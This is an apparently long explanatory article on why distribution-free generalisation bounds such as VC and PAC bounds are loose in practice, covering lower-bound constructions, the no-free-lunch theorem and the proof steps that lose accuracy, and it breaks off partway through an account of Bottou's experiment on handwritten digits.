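# Why worst-case generalisation bounds are loose in practice, and how much faster learning usually converges

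## What does a distribution-free generalisation bound promise?

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a learned model can do on new data than on the data it learned from. The best-known bounds are distribution-free, which means they hold with the same constants whatever process generates the data. This makes them usable when nothing is known about a problem, but also pessimistic, often extremely so, about ordinary problems. For example, a small neural network trained on 60,000 labelled images of handwritten digits misreads a few new digits in a hundred. The simplest distribution-free bound caps the difference between its error on new images and on the training images at 760 percentage points, although the difference cannot exceed 100.

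The setting is supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, give the example of medical images labelled 1 if they show a certain abnormality and 0 if they do not. The theory assumes that every pair of input and label is drawn independently from the same probability distribution D, which the learner does not know. This applies to both the n training examples and the new examples on which the model will later have to perform. The theory therefore does not cover a hospital that trains a model on scans from one machine and uses it on scans from another.

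The risk of a model, or hypothesis, h is its expected loss on a new example from D, written L(h). If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate on new data. The training error, L̂(h), is the average loss on the n training examples. We can compute it from those examples, but we can't compute the risk without knowing D. The generalisation gap is the risk minus the training error, so adding an upper bound on the gap to the training error gives an upper bound on the risk.

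The learner also needs a restricted set of candidates, the hypothesis class H. Hajek and Raginsky explain in *Statistical Learning Theory* (2019) that infinitely many curves pass exactly through any finite set of points, so without some restriction the learner cannot know which one to pick. But the restriction may exclude the best possible predictor, and the gap between that predictor and the best member of H is called the approximation error. If the learner then picks a worse member of H, the additional shortfall is the estimation error. Distribution-free bounds limit only the estimation error.

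### From one hypothesis to many

Suppose somebody picks a single hypothesis h before seeing any data. Each example then works like the toss of a biased coin, with heads for a mistake, and the training error is the share of heads in n tosses. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that this share strays far from the coin's true bias:

P( |L(h) − L̂(h)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

The bound is distribution-free because the right-hand side of the inequality does not depend on the true bias, L(h). The same bound holds for a coin that lands heads half the time and for one that almost never does. Setting the right-hand side equal to a tolerable probability of failure, δ, and solving for ε gives ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.0136, so with probability at least 95% the training error of h lies within 1.4 percentage points of its risk.

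This argument fails for a learned hypothesis. As Sutherland (2025) explains in *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes*, the choice of hypothesis depends on every example in the sample, so its losses on those examples are no longer independent. For example, suppose 1,000 hypotheses guess labels independently at random, each with a risk of exactly 50 per cent. On 10,000 examples, a typical hypothesis will have a training error within about half a percentage point of that, but the lowest error among the thousand will be about 48.4 per cent. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the rule of choosing a hypothesis with the lowest training error, will select the hypothesis with that error.

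The usual repair is to demand that the training error be accurate for every hypothesis in H at once. Then it does not matter which one the learner picks, or how. The literature calls this uniform convergence. For a finite class it takes only one more fact, the union bound: the probability that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Each of the |H| hypotheses has a misleading training error with probability at most 2·exp(−2nε²). The chance that any of them does is therefore at most 2|H|·exp(−2nε²), for every distribution, which is the form in which Hajek and Raginsky state the result. Setting this equal to δ gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every h in H,

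gap ≤ √( ln(2|H|/δ) / (2n) )

The bound depends on the logarithm of the class size, so adding hypotheses loosens it only slightly at first. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 2.3 points for a class of 1,000 hypotheses and at most 3.0 for a class of a million. The lucky guesser had a gap of 1.6 points, so the bound is not wildly loose for a class of 1,000. It also yields a guarantee for ERM. ERM selects a hypothesis whose training error is no higher than that of the lowest-risk hypothesis in H, and each of those two training errors differs from the corresponding risk by at most the bound. The risk of ERM's choice therefore exceeds the lowest risk in H by at most twice the bound, or 4.6 points for the class of 1,000.

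The logarithm of an enormous number can still be large, though. A network with 10 million bits of weights (some 300,000 weights at 32 bits each) is one of 2^(10 million) possible networks, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 6.93 million. With 60,000 examples, the formula gives √(6.93 million / 120,000), or about 7.6. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous, meaning that it is no better than what the range of the loss or random guessing already guarantees. A limit of 0.6 on the risk would also be vacuous if two labels were equally common, since coin-flipping achieves 0.5. A vacuous bound is still true, and the digit-reading network satisfies this one by about 750 percentage points.

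The formula needs an unrealistic amount of data to give even a weak guarantee. Sutherland calculates that for a 100-megabyte image network, which is small by current standards, it takes about 28 billion examples to guarantee with only 50% confidence that ERM comes within 20 percentage points of the best network in the class. This is partly because the union bound treats two networks as unrelated even if they differ by only 0.00001 in a single weight.

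### Counting labellings instead of hypotheses

Thresholds on a line are classifiers that output 1 for every x at or above some cut-off and 0 below it. There are infinitely many of them, so the finite-class formula gives no limit at all. Yet n distinct points on a line admit only n + 1 different labellings by thresholds, because sliding the cut-off between two neighbouring points changes no label. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, built their theory on this kind of count. Their growth function, m(n), is the largest number of distinct labellings that a class produces on any n points. They proved that it either equals 2^n for every n or stays below a polynomial in n, with nothing in between. They also proved that, for n of at least 2/ε², the chance that any hypothesis in the class has a gap above ε is at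 most

4·m(2n)·exp(−ε²n/8)

If the growth function is polynomial, this probability goes to zero as the sample grows, because the exponential term shrinks faster than the polynomial grows. This holds for any data distribution.

The doubling stops at the VC dimension, d, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, which is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds have d = 1, because a single point can get either label, but no threshold can give the left of two points a 1 and the right a 0. For linear classifiers, which divide the input space with a flat boundary, Sutherland (2025), in *Growth Functions and VC Dimension*, proves that d equals the number of input features if the boundary must pass through the origin, and one more than that if it may lie anywhere. The same lecture notes bound the expected value of the largest gap in the class by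 √((2d/n)(ln(n/d) + 1)). For 10,000 examples, this is 4.5 percentage points for thresholds and 34 for linear classifiers on 100 features. If such a linear classifier has a training error of 20 per cent on a balanced two-label task, its guarantee is an error of at most 54 per cent, which is worse than coin-flipping, even though there are about a hundred examples for every parameter.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, these gap bounds shrink like √(d/n). The rate is better in the realisable case, where some hypothesis in the class makes no errors. (The agnostic case doesn't assume this.) A finite class again shows why. A hypothesis with risk above ε makes no mistakes on n examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^n. By the union bound, the probability that at least one such hypothesis makes no mistakes is at most |H|(1 − ε)^n. Hajek and Raginsky conclude from this that ln(|H|/δ)/ε examples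 are enough for a learner that fits its sample perfectly. With 1,000 hypotheses, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the risk is then at most 0.1%, whereas the general formula gives a gap of up to 2.3 percentage points.

The difference arises because the learner can reject a hypothesis after one mistake if a perfect hypothesis exists. A hypothesis with a risk of 1 per cent makes its first mistake after about 100 examples on average. Without a perfect hypothesis, the learner has to compare two noisy averages, and telling a risk of 49 per cent from one of 50 per cent takes on the order of 10,000 examples.

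For a class of VC dimension d, the optimal sample size is of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε in the realisable case and (d + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic case (Zou, 2026, *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*). The excess risk over the best hypothesis in the class therefore falls like d/n in the realisable case and √(d/n) in the agnostic case, so halving it takes twice the data in the first case and four times the data in the second. No learner can improve on either order for all distributions at once.

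These rates took decades to establish. ERM attains the agnostic rate, but its guarantee in the realisable case has an extra logarithmic factor. Hanneke (2015) showed in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* that another learner attains the realisable rate. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) then covered the cases between the two. If the best hypothesis in the class has risk L*, the paper's learner has an excess risk of order √(L*·d/n) + d/n, leaving out the terms in δ. Setting L* to zero recovers the realisable rate, and a constant L* gives the agnostic one.

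### One sample size for all distributions

"PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct". Leslie Valiant introduced the framework in his 1984 paper *A Theory of the Learnable*. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) lists that paper among the key works that gave rise to computational learning theory. Blumer and colleagues (1989) combined Valiant's model with the distribution-free convergence results of Vapnik and Chervonenkis.

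In the agnostic version of PAC learning, which Sutherland (2025) sets out in *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*, an algorithm learns H if there is a function n(ε, δ) such that for every ε and δ, every distribution D, and every sample size of at least n(ε, δ), the algorithm's output has a risk within ε of the lowest in H, with probability at least 1 − δ. Because n(ε, δ) does not depend on D, the same sample size must be enough for every distribution, including ones that no scientist or engineer will ever meet.

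A distribution-free bound promises that one sample size suffices for every distribution. A much weaker promise is that each distribution has some sample size that suffices, which may be small for easy distributions and large for hard ones. In *A Theory of Universal Learning*, Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) call rates of the first kind uniform and rates of the second kind universal. The difference shows up in learning curves, which plot the expected error of one algorithm on one distribution as the sample size n grows. A uniform bound has to lie on or above the curves for all distributions at every n, so at best it traces their upper envelope. The curve that is highest at n = 100 may belong to a different distribution from the one that is highest at n = 10,000. The envelope can therefore fall slowly even if every curve beneath it falls fast.

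People often describe the uniform promise as a game against an adversary, but the word is misleading because this adversary acts only once. Knowing the hypothesis class, the algorithm and the sample size, it picks the distribution that suits the algorithm worst. The training examples and later test inputs are then drawn at random from that distribution, and the adversary cannot alter them or their labels. The parameter δ accounts for the chance of an unlucky training sample. In online learning, by contrast, an adversary presents the examples one by one while the theorist counts the learner's mistakes (Wang, 2026, *The combinatorial core of learning*). The pessimism of distribution-free bounds for independent samples comes from allowing for the worst distribution the learner could face, rather than from any interference with the data.

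### What it means to learn faster than a bound

If the error on a real problem falls faster than a bound suggests, the bound's constant may be too large. The theorem of Mathiasen and colleagues has an extreme constant of 200 million. Even for thresholds on a line, with a perfect threshold available and δ = 0.05, its limit on the risk drops below 1 only after about 1.6 billion examples. The theorem establishes the order of the rate, and any constant is enough for that. On a log-log plot, a real learning curve that differs from the bound only in its constant is parallel to the bound and below it.

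A larger exponent matters more, because its advantage grows with the sample. The error might fall like 1/n where the bound falls like 1/√n, which gives a steeper line on the same plot. Assumptions about the data can make this faster rate possible. Ben-David and colleagues assume that the input fully determines the label, though by a rule that may lie outside H. Under this assumption, if no two hypotheses in H disagree on more than K inputs, the sample size that suffices for small ε falls from order d/ε² to order K^(1/3)·d^(2/3)/ε, up to logarithms and terms in δ. This result doesn't improve the exponent for thresholds on the real line, because two different thresholds disagree on a whole interval of inputs.

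The error may also fall exponentially in n, rather than as a power of n. Bousquet and colleagues give the example of a finite class in the realisable case. Under any one distribution, the class has a smallest non-zero risk r, and a learner that fits its sample perfectly has an expected risk of at most |H|(1 − r)^n. With 1,000 hypotheses, r = 5 per cent and 400 examples, that is about one in a million. The distribution-free bound for the same class and sample size, at δ = 0.05, still allows a risk of 2.5 per cent. Both bounds are correct, but the distribution-free one must also cover distributions where r is much smaller. Under one of these, r could be 0.1 per cent, and the exponential formula would then give 670 at the same sample size, which is useless because risk cannot exceed 1.

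How fast error falls is a separate question from how loose a bound on the gap is. If a class contains a single hypothesis that is wrong half the time, there is nothing to learn, so the excess risk within the class is zero from the first example. The gap still shrinks only like 1/√n, as does the distance between the proportion of heads in a series of coin tosses and one half, and at 10,000 examples it is typically about half a percentage point. Now suppose the digit-reading network fits its training images perfectly and misreads 2 per cent of new ones. Its gap is 0.02 and its bound is 7.6, so the bound is 380 times too large. We can't tell from that ratio whether the network's error falls like 1/√n, like 1/n or exponentially, because the ratio comes from one sample size. Finding out requires training the network on samples of several sizes and measuring the error at each.

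## Which data distribution makes the bound tight?

A bound 380 times larger than the gap it limits may come from a wasteful proof, or it may be nearly tight for another data distribution. Such distributions exist for the optimal rates, which are d/n in the realisable case and √(d/n) in the agnostic case, and they are simple enough to analyse by hand. On them, every learner does as badly as the rate allows, up to a constant factor. A faster rate therefore requires a weaker guarantee, usually one whose constants depend on the distribution.

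### A few rare inputs

In the realisable case, the construction starts with a hypothesis class of VC dimension d and d inputs that it can label in every possible way. Of these inputs, d − 1 have a small probability p each, and the last has all the remaining probability. A fair coin toss for each input decides its permanent label. Some hypothesis in the class agrees with all d labels, so the problem is realisable.

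Nearly all of the n training examples will be copies of the heavy input, which teach the learner the same label over and over. The sample misses any given rare input with probability (1 − p)^n. When that happens, the learner knows nothing about the input's label, because the coin tosses were independent, and whatever it predicts is wrong half the time. Each such mistake adds p to the risk. Averaged over the coin tosses and the sample, the risk of any learner is therefore at least

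½ · (d − 1) · p · (1 − p)^n

The expected risk is highest when p is very close to 1/n. If p is far above 1/n, the sample will contain nearly every rare input. If it is far below, the sample will miss most of them, but mistakes on them add almost nothing to the risk. When p is close to 1/n, (1 − p)^n is about 1/e, or 0.37, and the expected risk is about 0.18(d − 1)/n.

This is an average over labellings, and some labelling must be at least as bad for the learner as the average. So every learner has some fixed realisable distribution on which its expected risk is at least this high. Antos and Lugosi (1997), in *Strong minimax lower bounds for learning*, trace the result to Vapnik and Chervonenkis. They compare it with an upper bound of d/n, which a learner devised by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth achieves on every distribution. For large d the two bounds differ by a factor of about 5.4,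 so a better learner or proof could improve the upper bound on worst-case expected risk by at most that factor.

A learner might still have a high average risk only because it does very badly on rare samples. Sutherland limits this possibility by using a variant of the same construction to show that, for every learner, there is a realisable distribution on which the risk exceeds (d − 1)/(32n) with a probability of more than 1 per cent. Higher confidence also requires more examples. Suppose two hypotheses differ on a single input of probability ε. The sample misses that input with probability (1 − ε)^n, and pushing this below δ takes about ln(1/δ)/ε examples. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1988), in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, combined both requirements and proved that distribution-free learning needs at least on the order of d/ε + ln(1/δ)/ε examples.

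### Coins that are almost fair

With noisy labels, seeing an input once is no longer enough to determine how to label it, which allows a harder construction. The d inputs are equally likely, and each input's label is drawn at random every time the input appears. For each input, one label is slightly more likely, with probability ½ + β/2, but the learner isn't given this label in advance. Predicting the other label raises the error rate at that input from ½ − β/2 to ½ + β/2, an increase of β.

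The learner sees about n/d tosses of each coin, and its best strategy is to predict the majority outcome. The worst bias is intermediate, because a large bias is easy to detect and a tiny one hardly affects the risk. It is about 0.75·√(d/n), at which the majority is wrong about 23 per cent of the time. Multiplying the bias by this error rate gives an expected excess risk of about 0.17·√(d/n) over the best hypothesis in the class. With 10 inputs and 1,000 examples, each coin gets about 100 tosses and lands on its favoured side 53.8 per cent of the time, so the learner's expected excess risk is about 1.7 percentage points.

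*Exact Lower Bounds for the Agnostic Probably-Approximately-Correct (PAC) Machine Learning Model* (Kontorovich and Pinelis, 2016) proves that the constant for this construction tends to exactly 0.16997 as n/d grows. ERM, which here amounts to majority voting, attains this constant in the limit. The best earlier lower bound that the paper cites implies a constant of only 0.00087, almost 200 times smaller, so much of the apparent gap between upper and lower bounds was due to weak lower bounds.

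The upper bounds have slack too. For d = 10 and n = 1,000, the VC bound in Sutherland's notes is 33 percentage points for the expected gap, and no smaller for ERM's expected excess risk. This is about twenty times what the biased coins produce. Other classes of the same VC dimension might be harder, and Kontorovich and Pinelis think current methods can't find an exact constant for the hardest of them. "Tight" therefore refers to the order of the rate, not the bound's numerical value.

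Mathiasen and colleagues match their upper bound with a lower bound of the same order for every level of best-in-class risk, including those between the two extremes. The lower bound applies even to learners that randomise or output a classifier from outside the class. The underlying arguments come from Luc Devroye, László Györfi and Gábor Lugosi.

### The worst case moves as the sample grows

All these constructions depend on the sample size n. The rare inputs have probability 1/n and the coins have a bias proportional to 1/√n, so the distribution that makes the bound tight changes as n grows.

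Suppose there are ten rare inputs, each with probability 1/1,000, and 1,000 training examples. About 990 of the examples land on the heavy input and about ten on the rare ones. Because some rare inputs appear more than once, the sample misses 3.7 of the ten on average. A learner that memorises the labels it has seen and guesses the rest at random gets half of the missed inputs wrong on average. Each wrong label adds 0.001 to the risk, so the learner's expected risk is 0.0018.

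If we collect 10,000 examples from the same source, each rare input turns up ten times on average, and the chance of missing any particular one is about 1 in 22,000. The expected risk is 2 × 10⁻⁷. The worst case at n = 10,000 is about 2 × 10⁻⁴, some 800 times higher, because the hardest source is now one whose rare inputs have a probability of 1/10,000. The table gives the expected risk of the same memorising learner for three sources and three sample sizes.

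| Probability of each rare input | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 0.018 | 0.000002 | 10⁻⁴⁵ |
| 1/1,000 | 0.0045 | 0.0018 | 0.0000002 |
| 1/10,000 | 0.0005 | 0.00045 | 0.00018 |

Each row is a learning curve that stays fairly flat until n reaches the reciprocal of the rare probability, then falls exponentially. The highest entry in each column lies on the diagonal, which falls exactly tenfold each time n grows tenfold. This is the 1/n rate of the distribution-free bound, though no single row follows it. Bousquet and colleagues point out that observing this rate in an experiment would require measuring learning curves for many distributions and keeping only the worst result at each sample size.

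The biased coins behave the same way, only more slowly. With ten inputs, a bias of 0.075 gives the highest excess risk at 1,000 examples. If the bias stays at 0.075, increasing the sample to 10,000 examples cuts the excess risk from 1.7 percentage points to about 0.07. The worst case over all biases falls only to 0.54 points, and it occurs at a bias of 0.024.

Slow rates can occur even when the distribution stays fixed as the sample grows. Antos and Lugosi prove that for several common classes, including linear classifiers, balls and simple neural networks, every learner has a fixed distribution on which its expected risk exceeds a value just below k/(2n) for infinitely many n, where k is roughly the number of parameters. Thresholds on a line show why. If the inputs are spread evenly over an interval, the learner knows only that the true cut-off lies between two neighbouring sample points,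 and the distance between those points shrinks like 1/n. A continuous distribution always has some region of probability about 1/n that the sample has missed, so the same source can supply a hard case at every sample size. The table's sources have only eleven possible inputs, so the sample eventually contains them all. There is a separate theory of which classes allow fast rates on every fixed distribution.

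### No free lunch

When the sample size n is at most half the VC dimension d, the construction doesn't need a heavy input. It uses 2n equally likely inputs that the class can label in every way, with labels chosen by coin tosses. The n examples cover at most half of these inputs, and the learner can only guess on the rest, so its expected risk is at least 1/4. Sutherland derives from this that for every learner and every n up to d/2, there is a realisable distribution on which the risk exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. This is one form of the no-free-lunch theorem. If the VC dimension is infinite, the theorem applies to every n, so no sample size suffices for all distributions.

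The theorem doesn't imply that any one distribution defeats the learner for ever, since the bad one depends on the sample size.

A stronger-sounding result of the same name goes back to David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer in the 1990s. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain it with bowls of oatmeal that differ in three yes-or-no features, giving eight possible bowls. Suppose we have tasted six of them. Each of the other two could be tasty or not, so there are four possible combinations. Whatever we predict for these two bowls, we will be right about both in one combination, about only one in two combinations, and about neither in one. Averaged over the four, the error on untasted bowls is one half. A rule that extends the pattern in the first six bowls therefore has the same average error as a rule that predicts the opposite of the pattern.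 Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average.

The argument's weak point is that it averages over all labellings with equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that this amounts to assuming that the bowls already tasted carry no information about the others, which makes learning impossible from the start. Wolpert himself wrote that he was not claiming that algorithms are equivalent in practice. A weaker statement holds without the average, namely that every rule for turning data into predictions does badly in some situation where another rule does well.

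Neither result predicts how well a network will do on handwritten digits, because the labels of digit images aren't random. Two images that differ in a few pixels nearly always show the same digit, and a learner can exploit that. Data from an unfamiliar field isn't random just because we know nothing about the field. Sutherland tells a story about a well-known theorist who supposedly overlooked this when some scientists asked him for help, replying that the no-free-lunch theorem made him useless to them because he didn't know their field.

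The theorem doesn't contradict the guarantees for ERM either, because those only compare the learned hypothesis with the best one in a chosen class, and they require enough data for the class's VC dimension. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe the class as a second input to the algorithm, alongside the data. The choice of class reflects beliefs about the problem. If those beliefs are wrong, the guarantee still holds, but even the best hypothesis in the class may be poor.

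### Should a guarantee have to cover every distribution?

The blog essay *The Cult of Universality in Statistical Learning Theory* (2010) compares testing an algorithm on the worst possible distribution to judging a tool on a task it wasn't designed for. Its main example is a linear classifier that, after training, memorises the examples it got wrong and returns the memorised label for any new input within a tiny distance of one of them. If the inputs have a smooth distribution, new ones almost never fall that close, so the classifier performs like an ordinary linear one. Yet it can fit any set of distinct training points perfectly, which makes its VC dimension infinite and its VC bound vacuous.

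The example shows how much a mild assumption can help, but it is weaker evidence against distribution-free guarantees in general, because one is available for this same classifier. With 10,000 fresh test examples, Hoeffding's inequality puts the classifier's risk within 1.4 percentage points of its test error with 95% confidence, whether or not the distribution is smooth. The bound that fails here is the one based only on the richness of the class.

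The essay instead proposes labelling a learning algorithm like a medicine. The analyst should specify which distributions it works for, how quickly it gets worse as the assumptions fail, and when it will certainly not work. The author argues in the comments that we always know something about our data, so a bound that ignores this knowledge is of little use on a real problem.

Defenders of distribution-free methods distrust assumptions about the distribution. In *U-PHIL*, a blog exchange about statistical assumptions, Larry Wasserman (2012) wrote: "Accuracy is an illusion if it comes from assumptions, not from data." He gave the example of a confidence interval for a median. With 100 independent measurements, the interval from the 40th smallest to the 61st smallest contains the true median at least 96 per cent of the time, whatever the distribution. For a question this simple, avoiding assumptions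 need not make the guarantee much looser, but the loss is far greater when a learner searches a large class. Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi make a related argument in the preface to *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition*, where they say nonparametric methods are attractive because they can converge for all distributions. However, this doesn't guarantee a single rate of convergence that holds for every distribution.

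The econometrician Aris Spanos replied to Wasserman that independent, identically distributed data are the most restrictive assumption he could think of, and one that economic data never satisfy. He preferred to make assumptions and test them thoroughly before drawing conclusions. This is a fair objection to the claim that distribution-free bounds assume nothing, but they do assume less. Langford points out in his thesis, *Quantitatively Tight Sample Complexity Bounds*, that independent sampling is the only condition of his bounds that a user can't verify when applying them. The user can look up the sample size and the training error. A bound that also requires a smooth distribution or rare label noise adds a condition that may be hard to test, especially for inputs with thousands of features, and if that condition is false, the bound may fail without warning.

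Langford also distinguishes three kinds of world. In the first, a teacher picks examples that help learning. In the second, an opponent picks examples to obstruct it. The third is oblivious, meaning that the examples come from a process that doesn't depend on whether anyone learns. He works with the oblivious world because he expects most learning problems to be of that kind. Exceptions include spam filtering, where people adapt their messages to defeat the classifier.

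A data source that does not respond to the learner fits the assumption of independent sampling, but it gives no reason to expect the worst distribution. Nothing in such a source would set the probability of rare inputs to 1/n for the sample size n that the engineer chooses. Langford accordingly identifies worst-case analysis as the main reason typical bounds require more examples than experiments show are needed. He still requires a bound to hold for every distribution, but looks for bounds that become smaller when the observed data are favourable.

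## Which steps of the proof lose accuracy on ordinary data?

The VC bound was about twenty times the excess risk even for the biased coins, which make learning as slow as the distribution-free rate allows. Most of that factor comes from looseness in the proof, unless some other class of the same VC dimension is much harder to learn.

Bottou, in *Making Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds accurate*, lists five places where a VC bound can lose accuracy. The bound has to hold for the worst data distribution. It also has to hold for the worst hypothesis in the class, even if no sensible learner would return it. The proof replaces the risk with the error on an imaginary second sample (symmetrisation). It estimates the number of possible labellings from the VC dimension rather than from the data. It also adds up the probabilities of many bad events, although several may happen together. Hoeffding's inequality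 can cause a further loss, because it allows every error rate to fluctuate as much as a fair coin does.

### Worst targets and worst learners

In *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning*, Haussler, Kearns and Schapire (1994) divide up the worst case differently to explain why practitioners found VC bounds so pessimistic. In the realisable case, a data distribution consists of the frequencies of the inputs and the rule that labels them (the target). VC analysis assumes the worst case for both. The construction with rare inputs needed both, since each rare input had a probability of about 1/n and the labels followed no pattern. If all the rare inputs had the same label, a learner could see that label in the sample, apply it to the rare inputs it had missed, and make hardly any mistakes. The paper therefore averages over targets, weighting each by how plausible it is beforehand.

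They also point out that the VC bound for the realisable case covers every rule that fits the training data perfectly, including one that always returns the worst of the perfect fits. As a more realistic case, Haussler and colleagues study a learner that picks one of the perfect fits at random. For thresholds on a line with evenly spread inputs, the difference is modest. The worst threshold that fits n examples has an expected risk of about 1.5/n, and a random one about 0.67/n.

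Even when no hypothesis is perfect, most learners favour those with few training errors. Bousquet (2003), in *New Approaches to Statistical Learning Theory*, concludes that the size of the whole class matters less than the size of the part with small error. A network with 10 million bits of weights can represent a vast number of functions that misclassify nine digits in ten, and the simple bound counts all of them even though training will not return any. One remedy is to group the hypotheses into shells by their risk and count each shell separately.

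### The imaginary second sample

Two thresholds can agree on every training example and still have different risks, so counting labellings of the training sample alone isn't enough. Vapnik and Chervonenkis therefore imagine a second sample of n examples and compare each hypothesis's errors on the two samples, so that only the labellings of these 2n points matter.

This step loosens the bound. The chance that some hypothesis has a gap above ε is at most twice the chance that some hypothesis has error rates on the two samples that differ by more than ε/2. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many examples, and the second sample adds noise of its own. The exponent in their theorem is therefore −nε²/8, compared with −2nε² in Hoeffding's inequality. For the same number of hypotheses and the same probability of failure, the theorem allows a gap about four times as large as Hoeffding's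 inequality does.

Much of this loss is avoidable. In *Improved Vapnik Cervonenkis Bounds*, Catoni allows the imaginary sample to be much larger than the real one, which brings its error rate closer to the risk. His example has 1,000 training examples, a VC dimension of 10, a training error of 20 per cent and a 1 per cent probability that the bound fails. With two samples of equal size, one of his bounds limits the risk to 46.0 per cent. With an imaginary sample 19 times as large as the real one, a closely related bound limits it to 42.6 per cent. In the best versions of his bounds, the limit on the risk is only 0.1 percentage points higher than the limit on the error in a real second sample.

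The proof also replaces the number of labellings that the class can produce on the 2n points with an upper limit that depends only on n and the VC dimension. Real data may allow far fewer labellings. Suppose the inputs have 100 features that are all weighted sums of the same five quantities. The inputs then lie in a five-dimensional subspace, so a linear classifier whose boundary passes through the origin can produce no more labellings than one with five features. For 10,000 examples, using five dimensions instead of 100 in the formula from Sutherland's notes reduces the expected largest gap from 34 percentage points to 9.

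### Rare errors fluctuate less

A loss that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has variance p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for a hypothesis that is wrong half the time and about 0.01 for one that is wrong 1 per cent of the time. The standard deviation of the training error on n examples is √(p(1 − p)/n), so with 10,000 examples it is 0.5 percentage points for the first hypothesis and 0.1 for the second.

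Hoeffding's inequality gives both hypotheses the same margin of 1.36 points at 95% confidence. A margin of about 1.0 point would be enough for the first and 0.2 for the second, so Hoeffding's margin is nearly seven times as wide as necessary for the more accurate hypothesis.

The same effect helps explain why realisable problems allow a faster rate. If the risk is about 1/n, the standard deviation of the training error is also about 1/n, rather than 1/√n.

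Catoni's example shows how much a better variance term can improve a VC bound. The first row of the table gives the result of applying the 1971 theorem to his numbers, and he calculated the other three limits himself.

| Bound | Limit on the risk |
|---|---|
| Vapnik and Chervonenkis's theorem of 1971 | 0.94 |
| A later bound by Vapnik, which tightens when training errors are rare | 0.61 |
| Catoni's bound with the variance approximated by p | 0.52 |
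| Catoni's bound with the variance p(1 − p) | 0.43 |

Approximating the variance by p is accurate when errors are rare, but gives twice the true value when p is one half. Using the true variance brings the limit below 0.5, which makes the bound informative when the two labels are equally common.

Even the lowest of these four limits is 23 percentage points above the training error. For a single hypothesis chosen in advance, with the same training error, the margin would be only about 3 points. The other 20 or so points are needed because the learner chooses its hypothesis from a class.

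### Hypotheses that make the same mistakes

The union bound is exact if no two bad events can happen together, and nearly exact if the events are rare and independent. Similar hypotheses satisfy neither condition, because if one has a misleadingly low training error, the others probably do too. Bousquet therefore argues that the number of functions in a class matters less than how strongly their errors are correlated.

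On 10,000 examples, the luckiest of the thousand independent guessers described earlier had a gap of about 1.6 percentage points. If the thousand are instead copies of one guesser, each with its answers reversed on its own random 1 per cent of inputs, every copy still has a risk of 50 per cent, but the copy with the lowest training error has an average gap of about 0.3 points. The union bound is 2.3 points in both cases.

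Vorontsov (2011), in *Recent Advances on Generalization Bounds*, separates this loss from the loss due to covering the worst hypothesis. He takes a fixed set of examples and considers every way of splitting it into a training part and a test part. The probability of an event is then the share of splits in which it happens. One case he considers is a chain of threshold classifiers in which each makes all the mistakes of the one before it, plus one more.

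Suppose there are 200 points on a line, 100 of them to the right of the true cut-off. The class contains the true cut-off and the 100 cut-offs that are 1 to 100 points too far right. We split the points at random into 100 training points and 100 test points, and ask how often the test error exceeds the training error by at least 5 percentage points.

A learner that fits the training half perfectly can have such a gap only if the five points just to the right of the true cut-off all land in the test half. This happens in 3 per cent of splits, even for a learner that always picks the worst perfect fit. In 63 per cent of splits, at least one of the 101 hypotheses has such a gap. The union bound adds the probabilities for the individual hypotheses, which gives about 20, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Covering every hypothesis therefore multiplies the 3 per cent by about 20, and the union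 bound multiplies the result by about another 30. Vorontsov's bound accounts for the overlap and for the learner's tendency to pick hypotheses with low error, and it is exact on chains like this one.

Large image classifiers also tend to make mistakes on the same images. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 models on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85 per cent of the images, compared with the 62 per cent expected if their mistakes were independent. Suppose we want every model's measured accuracy to be within one percentage point of its true accuracy, with 95 per cent confidence. For models of average accuracy and 50,000 test images, the plain union bound guarantees this for up to 257,397 models chosen in advance. A bound that uses the similarity between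 pairs of models guarantees it for about four times as many.

For a fixed number of models, that gain narrows the margin by only about 4 per cent, because the margin depends on the logarithm of the number of models. Mania and colleagues gain several more orders of magnitude in the number of models with a further assumption about how the predictions of many models are related.

Language models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both answer a question wrongly, they give the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time in one dataset and 60 per cent in another, at least about double the baseline. More accurate models agree more often. This is only indirect evidence about the union bound, whose accuracy depends on whether models fail on the same questions rather than whether they give the same wrong answer.

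### Bottou's experiment with handwritten digits

Bottou measured the overlap among networks that a real training procedure produces. He used 1,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and LeNet5, an image-recognition network from the 1990s with 60,000 adjustable parameters. He split the images into two halves of 500, trained the network on one half and tested it on the other. He did this 1,000 times, with a new random split but the same initial weights each time. The median training error was 0.075 and the median test error was 0.14, so the typical gap was about 6.5 percentage points.

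He describes each trained network by its misclassification vector, a list of 1,000 zeros and ones that records which images the network gets wrong. Two networks with different weights but the same vector have the same training and test errors on every split, so he can count vectors instead of networks.

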